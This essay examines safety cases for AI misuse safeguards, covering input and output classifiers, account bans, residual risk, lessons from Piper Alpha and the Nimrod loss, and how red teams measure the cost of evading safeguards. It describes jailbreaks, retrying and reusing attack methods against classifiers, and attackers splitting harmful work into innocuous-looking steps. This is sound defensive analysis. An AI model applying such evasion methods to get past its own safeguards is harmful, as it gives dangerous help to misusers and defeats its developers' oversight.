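# Safety cases for AI misuse safeguards: from safeguard tests to residual risk estimates

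## Misuse safeguards, safety cases and residual risk

A misuse safeguard is a measure that keeps users from getting harmful help from an AI model. Large language models can now draft laboratory protocols and find flaws in software, and the companies that build them sell access to almost anyone. Most users have ordinary purposes. To guard against the few who do not, developers train their models to refuse certain requests, run separate software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep seeking harmful help. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and aircraft, and researchers have begun to write them for AI models. A safety case for misuse safeguards is meant to combine scattered test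 results into an estimate of the risk that remains.

The need for a safety case becomes clear when a developer must decide whether to release a model. By then the developer knows what share of a set of attacks its blocking software stops. It also knows how long a red team (people rewarded for getting past the safeguards) spent looking for a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model answers what it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that outside participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a universal jailbreak, a reusable rewording that works on any harmful request. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes other tests in which the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break the biological safeguards of one leading system and over seven hours to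 break those of another. The two systems were released six months apart.

The 4,720 hours are the total time spent by everyone who took part, while the seven hours are the effort behind one successful attack. Neither number is enough to settle the decision. If breaking the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, an attacker gains nothing by trying, and experts can see this without a calculation. Seven hours of an expert's time is harder to interpret. The institute's testers expect that a novice would need far longer, but someone ready to spend months on a weapon might accept the delay. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so waiting for unbreakable safeguards would not solve the problem. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the open question of which measurements of a safeguard should count and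 what value of each is good enough for a given level of risk.

### The usual safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose safeguards resemble those that Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in the same year. Before a user can send any request, the developer asks for proof of identity, much as a bank does under "know your customer" rules, so that a person who loses one account cannot easily open another.

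The request then reaches an input classifier, a separate model that sorts text into harmful and harmless, immediately rejects harmful requests and logs them. The remaining requests go to the main model, which has had refusal training on written principles that forbid help with certain kinds of harm. An output classifier then checks the request and the draft answer together and blocks the answer if the pair looks dangerous. Developers vary this arrangement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a product that carries out tasks on the web, describes two tiers of monitoring. A fast classifier flags content related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see it.

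The safeguards described so far act within a single exchange, while the remaining ones work over days or weeks. Offline monitoring checks past conversations with stronger classifiers, which can be slow because no user is waiting. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that they cannot intervene immediately in a specific case. Account enforcement uses the logs to decide which users to act against. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the person to the authorities. A jailbreak bounty pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. The developer in the example also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops to what a novice might pay. Patching uses newly discovered jailbreaks to train the model and the classifiers.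 The example assumes an update every 24 hours, whereas Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts such measures by purpose. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards stop threat actors from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective as attacks change. Most testing so far has focused on the model itself. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that current evaluations do not cover the full set of safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after release. Safeguards on the same model may also differ between customers. Anthropic,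 for example, exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier actions.

All these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone who has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can switch off the classifiers and easily remove the refusals.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three working parts, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define as follows. A claim is a statement about the world, for instance about what a system can do. Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly: test results, expert opinion, logs, an outside review. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Claims at the top of a case tend to be too broad to prove, so the author breaks them down until each is specific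 enough to test. A case about safeguards, cut down to four lines, might run like this:

- Claim: With its safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm from novices attempting a biological attack above the developer's threshold.
- Supporting claim: Getting past the safeguards takes a novice more time than the assistant's help would save.
- Argument: Members of the red team are more skilled than novices and at least as well equipped, so the time they needed is a low estimate of the time a novice would need.
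- Evidence: Logs of the hours each red team member spent and the requests each got answered, set beside experts' estimates of the hours saved.

Test reports usually lack the third line, which is also the weakest part of this small case. Suppose a skilled stranger finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online. A novice can then copy it in minutes. The logs are still correct, but the times in them are no longer a lower bound on how long a novice needs. Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution: the author proves something about one object (the red team) and applies it to a similar one (the novice), assuming the two are alike, and that assumption needs its own support. The full case by Clymer and colleagues supports such assumptions with a tree of claims.

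Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe it and report its test results. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent reports that the product correctly refused high-stakes financial tasks in 89% of trials, compared with 98% for an earlier product. Whether the drop matters depends on what other safeguards are in place and what a failed refusal leads to, and a benchmark score doesn't measure either. A system card can contain parts of a safety case without being one. The biology section of the same card makes three claims, about the robustness of the safeguards, enforcement against users and control of access, and attaches tests to them.

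Compliance checklists also fall short because a developer can truthfully tick "tested with the best available techniques" without having shown that the risk is acceptable. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define safety cases by their focus on outcomes rather than processes. They say the reader should assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, and that every case should state its scope, meaning the conditions of use under which it holds.

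### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can make an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards. Or the developer can concede that the model might be able to, and argue that the safeguards prevent the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this second argument a control safety case.

An argument that a model is unable to do harm is much easier to defend than one that relies on safeguards. Developers can support an inability argument by giving the unprotected model tasks similar to the dangerous work and showing that it fails them. For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues give the example of a testable claim that a system scored no higher than an apprentice on a set of exercises in finding software flaws. A safeguards argument must also account for attackers, who learn from one another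 and, after release, far outnumber any red team. When Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they stated them explicitly.

In 2025 it became hard to maintain that frontier models give no real help with biological misuse. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to these models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible protocol is still some way from a successful experiment, and further from a weapon.

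Anthropic changed course when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, but it could not rule this out, so it applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections as a precaution. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT agent in July. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but a series of small improvements had brought its models to the edge of the company's "High" capability level, so it treated the model as if it had crossed that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports the same decision for the reasoning model released under that name. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies did the same over the year.

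Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous, but they could no longer prove that it was harmless. Under the burden of proof that Buhl and colleagues describe, that is enough to defeat an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues start from the harder assumption that tests have confirmed the danger, so their argument depends entirely on the safeguards.

### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all safeguards. The idea comes from safety engineering, where nobody expects it to be zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the usual practice: the developer documents every step taken to reduce a risk, and a "risk owner", the party answerable for the system, either accepts the remaining risk or commits more resources to reducing it. In the paper's example, training on human feedback makes a model refuse requests for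 help with weapons, but imperfectly, so the developer adds another kind of safety training. Residual risk can also include problems that the safeguards create. In the same example, the feedback training makes the model more inclined to flatter its users, which the risk owner may decide to accept.

Some residual risk is left by choice. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists what the measures do not aim to stop, including non-universal jailbreaks and the extraction of single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. The company reasons that the attacks it fears need long processes and repeated help from the model. If that is wrong for some route to harm, the risk from that route remains.

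Residual risk is easy to confuse with pre-mitigation risk and with uplift. An example with invented figures illustrates the difference. Suppose that novices attempting some kind of attack would cause, on average, 10 units of harm a year if the model did not exist, 50 if it were available without safeguards, and 14 if it were available with them.

| Quantity | Meaning | Units of harm a year |
|---|---|---|
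| Pre-mitigation risk | Harm expected if the model were available without safeguards | 50 |
| Residual risk | Harm expected with the model and its safeguards | 14 |
| Uplift | Residual risk minus the harm expected without the model | 4 |

The choice between the last two matters when the rest of the world changes. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and expected harm rises from 10 to 45 without the first developer's model and from 14 to 46 with it. The developer's uplift has fallen from 4 to 1, while the risk the public faces has more than tripled. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, allows for the possibility that a rival's release will raise the baseline and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The same policy requires an internal Safeguards Report that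 assesses the residual risk of severe harm from each deployment. Clymer and colleagues set their threshold on the increase in risk, so in the terms of the table, the 4 must stay below the limit.

### The five principles

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025, sets out a five-step procedure for judging safeguards.

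1. State the requirements. The developer turns a general policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a statement of what the safeguards must prevent, by whom and on what assumptions.
2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists the system, access and maintenance safeguards it intends to use. Security against theft of the model is outside the guidance.
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. This can come from red teams, from fixed sets of test requests or from automated attacks, and third parties should gather some of it or check it.
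4. Plan regular reassessment, because safeguards that hold on the day of release can fail once new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan suffice. The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so, and ideally shares it with outside reviewers.

Parts of this already appear in company documents. Anthropic has published a safeguards report whose "safeguards plan" lists real-time classifiers, stronger offline ones and exemptions for some users. The hardest step is getting from the documented evidence to the final decision. The institute asks developers to justify that decision but prescribes no method, so a developer could satisfy the wording with a few paragraphs of opinion. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, wrote their example to fill in the procedure. They meet the first step by describing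 the attacker and the route to harm in detail. They then measure how long a red team needs to get harmful requests answered, convert that time into expected harm, and keep measuring after release. The developer in their example releases the model only if the resulting estimate is below a threshold fixed beforehand.

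## The safety-case argument carried over from other industries

Regulators once judged an industrial plant mainly by whether its builders had followed detailed design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to examine the whole system's safety. A safety case makes the operator responsible for explaining why the installation is safe enough, and the regulator judges the explanation. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt the method formally, in 1965.

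### Piper Alpha and the limits of tolerable risk

The offshore oil industry followed after the loss of Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 one shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the next shift, unaware of this, started the pump. The leak ignited and 167 people died, many of them while waiting for rescue in the accommodation block. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards, brought them under control and provided a refuge where people could survive until they escaped. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this law, and an operator could not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its case.

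Nuclear sites work in a similar way. An operator needs a licence, whose conditions require it to produce safety cases. *Safety cases*, a guide by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, covers the safety case through the successive stages of a facility's life.

British law requires operators to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so they must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Take a hypothetical valve that would prevent harm valued at £1 million. The operator should still fit it if it costs £1.5 million, but could reasonably refuse if it costs £50 million.

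The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives numerical guidelines for this duty. They apply to one person's risk of death in a year.

| Annual risk of death | How the Executive treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable only if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
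| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

The Executive has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

An operator in the middle band has met the upper limit but must still keep reducing the risk. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case for AI misuse has only an upper limit, its risk threshold. They expect developers to keep improving safeguards once risk is below that threshold, but their argument does not depend on this.

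### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up with a Ministry of Defence project team. The defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the findings quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

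The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave later told an audience of nuclear engineers, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the people who wrote the case had left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had taken part, and few of them knew the document existed.

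The people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks over those years, which had long since stopped worrying anyone. Haddon-Cave found the same habit in military safety cases generally. He called them "self-fulfilling prophesies" because people wrote them to argue that a platform was safe, without asking what might make it unsafe.

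Other industries had the same trouble. Lord Cullen led another inquiry after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. A former inspector of railways told him that auditors checked paper trails but seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that asking people to show that a system is safe tends to make them look for evidence that it is and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, working back from each possible accident to its causes. In defence of safety cases, Buhl and colleagues point out that a written argument helps outsiders find the weak step in a developer's reasoning, though this requires outsiders who are able and willing to challenge it. Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety arguments at the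 University of York, included a shortage of people with the skill to challenge the assumptions among seven traps in writing safety cases. Whether safety cases reduce accidents remains uncertain. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method and change how people used it. He proposed the name "risk cases" to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk. He also wanted the armed forces to write the cases themselves, with front-line staff closely involved, and to keep them short. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid had urged that a case should argue that the risks are under control, and point out where they are not, instead of declaring the system safe.

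In a December 2009 statement on the review, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last, and the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), part of its current safety rules, still uses "safety cases". But safety guidance still covers his criticisms. The nuclear guide for inspectors has an appendix on them, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls.

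### What misuse changes

Physical hazards such as a hot pipe do not adapt to an operator's precautions, but a person trying to misuse an AI model changes tactics when the first attempt fails, and a published jailbreak may work for everyone. Failures that would be separate events in a chemical plant can therefore happen together. This is a problem for techniques such as layer of protection analysis, in which engineers multiply the failure rates of barriers they treat as independent. Security engineers are used to adversaries, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety cases and security cases have historically belonged to separate fields, and that attempts to join them have run into practical difficulties.

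AI developers also lack a long record of failures. Offshore operators can estimate how often a valve leaks because the industry has collected such data for decades. Nobody has comparable data on mass-casualty attacks carried out with AI help, so developers have to rely on expert judgement, and an argument built on it must express how doubtful each step is. Even a long record without accidents can mislead, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did. A few months without an attack after a model's release are much weaker evidence, particularly if an attack would take months to prepare.

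The third difference is that a developer cannot work out from a model's weights which requests the model will answer, so the developer has to test it and generalise from a sample. An aircraft engineer, by contrast, can calculate the load on a wing from drawings and the properties of the metal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* predicts that formal methods, mathematical proofs that software has a given property, will be hard to apply to large neural networks. Engineers already doubt how practical such proofs are for ordinary software.

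### Where AI safety cases fall short of established practice

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* was written by three researchers at the University of York, where Kelly and McDermid developed much of the safety-case method. The paper accepts that safety cases could help with AI, but argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the prestige while leaving out much of the practice. If so, the success of safety cases in aviation gives little reason to trust them for AI.

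Their main objection is that most AI safety cases start with a finished model, whereas in established practice the safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI developer tests the model, finds nothing too dangerous and argues that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft makers also test, for example by simulating collisions with birds, but their argument for safety rests mainly on the choices they made during design. For misuse, one such choice would be to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns what the safeguards would otherwise have to protect. Clymer and colleagues mention this in an appendix, where they call its effectiveness an open question, and their example does not use it.

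The York researchers also say that AI safety cases lack a systematic hazard analysis. A safety engineer lists what could cause harm, removes those hazards where possible and reduces the rest. A hazard log records each hazard and the action it requires. AI researchers have usually begun with a few catastrophic possibilities, and the York researchers ask how these are chosen. They also criticise a step in the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, where the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

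These criticisms apply only partly to the misuse example. Its developer keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available, so the document is unlikely to be filed away and forgotten. The criticism about starting late is harder to answer, because the example begins when the developer already has a dangerous model and is deciding whether to release it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity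 that nobody designed. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers would review each case and that any one of them could veto the run. The performance reviews of managers responsible for the run would also cover the safety case, which should make them more likely to take responsibility for it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They mainly address models that act against their developer's wishes during training, so they do little to show whether a released model's safeguards will stop a determined user. By November the company had begun to use safety cases, which it had previously only aimed to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes and says that a model must pass a safety review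 before moving to the next stage.

The same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose first assessments will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. These people have the skills to challenge an argument, skills that Kelly found lacking. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

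### The claim tree for misuse safeguards

Clymer and colleagues number the claims in their tree from C0, the conclusion, to C3. In the table, X is a class of risks (such as biological attacks), Y is one route to harm within that class, and T is the risk threshold.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise risk in class X above T | States the conclusion on which release depends |
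| C1 | Only pathway Y could raise risk in class X above T | Lets the developer examine one route to harm |
| C2 | With safeguards in place and procedures followed, risk through Y stays below T | Carries the main argument |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | Limits how long a failure can last |
| C2.2 | Safeguard evaluations give a conservative estimate of risk one month ahead | Turns test results into a forecast |
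| C2.2.1 | The main evaluation does not overstate the safeguards | Applies the red team's results to real attackers |
| C2.2.2 | The estimated time cost of account bans is conservative | Adds a safeguard that the developer tests separately |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model does not understate current risk | Converts time spent on evasion into expected harm |
| C2.2.4 | The model also covers a sudden collapse of the safeguards | Allows for the worst case during the month of repair |
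| C2.3 | The forecast is below T, and repair within a month keeps risk there | Compares the estimate with the limit |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place and remain effective | Supplies the condition on which C2 depends |

C2.2.1 needs the most support. The test requests must resemble what an attacker would ask, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in deployment. The red team must be more competent than the attackers, and properly equipped and motivated. The model must behave the same way during the test as it does in use. If any of these conditions fails, the estimate of how much effort evasion takes may be too high, and the error carries through to every later step.

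"Expert assessment" is the only evidence given for C1, for the choice of test requests and for both claims about the uplift model. Expert judgement is legitimate evidence, and for a hypothetical developer it has to serve as a placeholder. In a real case, that phrase alone would leave the reader in the same position as the York researchers with the cyberattack template, so the developer would need to say who the experts were, what they looked at and why they reached their view.

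C2.3 has a different weakness. Clymer and colleagues say it follows from the definition of the threshold, but the definition only sets the limit. Whether the forecast falls below that limit is a factual question, so a real developer would have to give its forecast and show how it reached that number.

The York researchers' complaint about hazard analysis applies to C1, since a developer can exclude the other pathways only after looking for them. The tree could also turn into the kind of exercise that Haddon-Cave described, because every branch supports the conclusion and there is no branch for evidence against it. The red team protects against this in the example because its members earn more by defeating the safeguards, but nobody has a similar incentive to refute C1.

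### Testing premise C1

Clymer and colleagues word C1 more narrowly in their paper's summary than in the full tree. In the summary, C1 is the claim that the assistant can pose risks in class X only by helping novices along pathway Y. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The word "novice" does not appear in the full tree's C1, but the restriction remains because the rest of the calculation still counts only novices.

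Limiting the analysis to novices makes the problem manageable. Novices are numerous, they lack the knowledge that a chatbot can supply, and a developer can find red team members who are better than novices at getting past safeguards. Skilled groups are rarer and need less help. If the model adds almost nothing to what such a group can already do, leaving the group out changes the risk estimate very little.

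But rarity alone does not justify leaving them out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 novices a year attempt an attack and that the safeguarded model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. That adds 0.005 successful attacks a year. Suppose also that one skilled group makes an attempt every five years and that the model raises its chance of success from 10% to 15%. That adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, twice as many as all the novices add, from a group the example leaves out. Each success by the skilled group might also do more harm.

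A developer working on cyber risks cannot assume that its only dangerous users are amateurs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers posed as security testers and split the work into steps that looked harmless. The episode involved espionage, which is far less severe than an attack causing mass casualties, and it does not show how much the tool improved on what the group could have done alone.

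Including skilled groups would also undermine other parts of the tree. C2.2.1 depends on red team members being more competent than the attackers, which is plausible for a novice with a small budget but doubtful for a state agency. The bounty programme buys only black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford, so a richer buyer could still get the expensive ones. A skilled group may also be willing to spend much more time than is estimated for a lone amateur.

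Evidence about novices does not transfer to experts either. The AI Security Institute's finding about non-experts and virus recovery protocols is weak evidence about trained virologists. To defend C1 against this objection, a developer would need studies in which experienced people attempt difficult parts of the work with and without the model and gain very little from it.

The restriction to a single pathway raises a similar difficulty. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method becomes harder to apply when there are many pathways to harm. They suggest testing the safeguards on tasks that are especially easy or close to innocent uses, reasoning that users who cannot get help with those will not get help with the others. This works only if the developer knows roughly what the other tasks are. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as the ability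 to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the ability to introduce unprecedented new ones. For a model that might have Critical capability, a list of pathways taken from past attacks is weak support for C1.

A developer could drop C1 and build a separate branch for each combination of attacker and pathway. It would then have to sum the branches' risk estimates before comparing the total with the threshold, T, because three branches each just below T could total almost three times T.

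### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Offshore, the operator writes the safety case, but the regulator decides whether to accept it and publishes its view of what is tolerable. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer does both jobs. It converts the risk levels in its own safety policy into numbers, aiming for the safeguarded model to carry no more risk than a less capable model without safeguards. If the policy was too lenient about the less capable model, T will be too lenient as well.

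Company policies give little help with the conversion. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with High capability. High and Critical are levels of capability, so the developer still has to decide how many expected deaths, or how much expected damage, to permit at each level.

As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. For an event of exactly 1,000 deaths, that comes to 0.0001 expected deaths a year. By the same arithmetic, the Health and Safety Executive's guideline for accidents with 50 deaths comes to 0.01, a hundred times as many. A stricter limit makes sense for a product with users all over the world, whereas the guideline applies to a single industrial site. But no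 red team exercise could confirm a rate as low as once in ten million years, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the experts' assumptions about attackers.

The European Union asks developers to set and justify their own risk limits. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, a developer that signs must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add risk estimates, and may use other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk. It must explain why meeting these criteria makes each risk and the overall risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that people will get around the safeguards. The developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if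 it finds the risks acceptable.

A safety case like the one by Clymer and colleagues could supply much of that justification. But the Code does not require an estimate of expected harm, so a developer could also comply by using capability tiers and giving a reasoned explanation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company's practices align with the Code and with a Californian law on frontier AI. Those practices are still based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so its account of legal compliance uses the company's own thresholds.

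Industry may be the first to set common limits. Thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Their proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

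## Evasion cost and how red teams measure it

Evasion cost is the time an actor must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues write it as E(r), where r is the number of requests, and treat it as a random variable because two people who want the same ten answers will need different amounts of time. Claim C2.2.1 in their tree is, in effect, that the developer has not overestimated evasion cost. How large r has to be depends on the kind of harm. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expects a non-expert working on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months.

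### Block rates and retries

Developers usually publish measurements other than evasion cost, such as the attack success rate, which is the share of a set of attacks that work. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own training. The classifiers also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Developers track this false-refusal rate because a model that refused every request would stop every attack, but nobody would use it.

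Neither percentage measures how long evasion takes, because an attacker who fails can try again. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of attacks, and an attacker needs 30 answers and spends two minutes on each attempt. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, each answer takes 20 attempts on average, and all 30 take about 20 hours. Suppose instead that 5% of the attack methods in circulation always work and the rest never do. The attacker again needs about 20 attempts to find a working method, but can then reuse it for the other 29 requests and finish in just over an hour and a half. A test that ran every method on every request would give a block rate of 95% in both cases. Retrying is harder if the developer bans accounts, which the safety case counts separately.

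Red teams also commonly report whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. That result depends on how long people searched and how many questions a jailbreak had to answer to count as universal. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's first red-team exercise set the goal of finding a single jailbreak for all ten forbidden questions. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. An evasion cost curve includes such partial successes.

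### From requests to curves

The evaluation that Clymer and colleagues describe begins with a set of harmful requests, written by specialists in the threat to match what an attacker would need at each stage of the work. The developer keeps the requests from the team that builds the safeguards so that the team cannot tune the safeguards to them. Some real requests may be too dangerous to show to a red team. The developer can replace these with safer ones if it can explain why the replacements are a fair substitute.

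The red team then tries to get a safeguarded copy of the assistant to answer these requests. Its members can send any input, take the requests in any order and submit whichever parts of the output they think contain the requested information. A grader scores each submission from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the pre-mitigation model gives). The red-teamer sees the score, can resubmit after a short wait, and moves on once the score is high enough.

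Anthropic's tests use a similar scale. A language model first lists the details that a good answer to each question should contain. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, another model then checks how many of the listed topics an answer covers, whether it uses the terms in the right context and whether it offers concrete steps. An answer usually counts as harmful if it earns at least half the marks of an unprotected model's answer.

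Scoring answers on a scale is useful because a jailbreak can lower the quality of the answers it obtains. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper on the successor system, describes a test of two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4. Either would get an attacker more answers, but less reliable ones. The model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other.

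The result also depends on what the red team knows. A developer could hide the correct answers and penalise wrong submissions heavily, which comes closest to the position of a novice, who loses time by acting on bad information. Showing the red team the correct answers in advance makes the task easiest. Clymer and colleagues choose a middle course, hiding the answers but not penalising wrong submissions.

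Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The table gives three invented curves for a set of 20 requests.

| Hours spent | Red-teamer A | Red-teamer B | Red-teamer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| 120 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

A found a universal jailbreak after about 60 hours and soon got answers to most of the requests in the set. B never found one, but got past the safeguards one request at a time and reached five answers before A did. B's evasion cost is therefore lower for an attack that needs five answers, but A's is far lower for an attack that needs 18. C's evasion cost for five answers is more than 120 hours, but the exact figure is unknown.

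Finally, the developer combines the curves into a single distribution, which gives the probability of having fulfilled a given number of requests after a given number of hours. An average would hide how much the red-teamers differ. After 80 hours, the three have fulfilled an average of about nine requests each, which is close to B's total but far from the other two. The developer also has to extend the distribution beyond the hours and requests it tested. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult, which is one reason they want red teams to test continuously.

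### Red-team results for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to its first exercise. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes, 183 actively participated over two months and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one. The paper estimates the total time at 4,720 hours, and Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is close to the lower limit of that estimate.

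The red teamers attacked a prototype that refused many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's web page on *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company used synthetic evaluations to test an updated version, which had the 0.38% increase in refusals. The thousands of hours of red teaming were therefore spent on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

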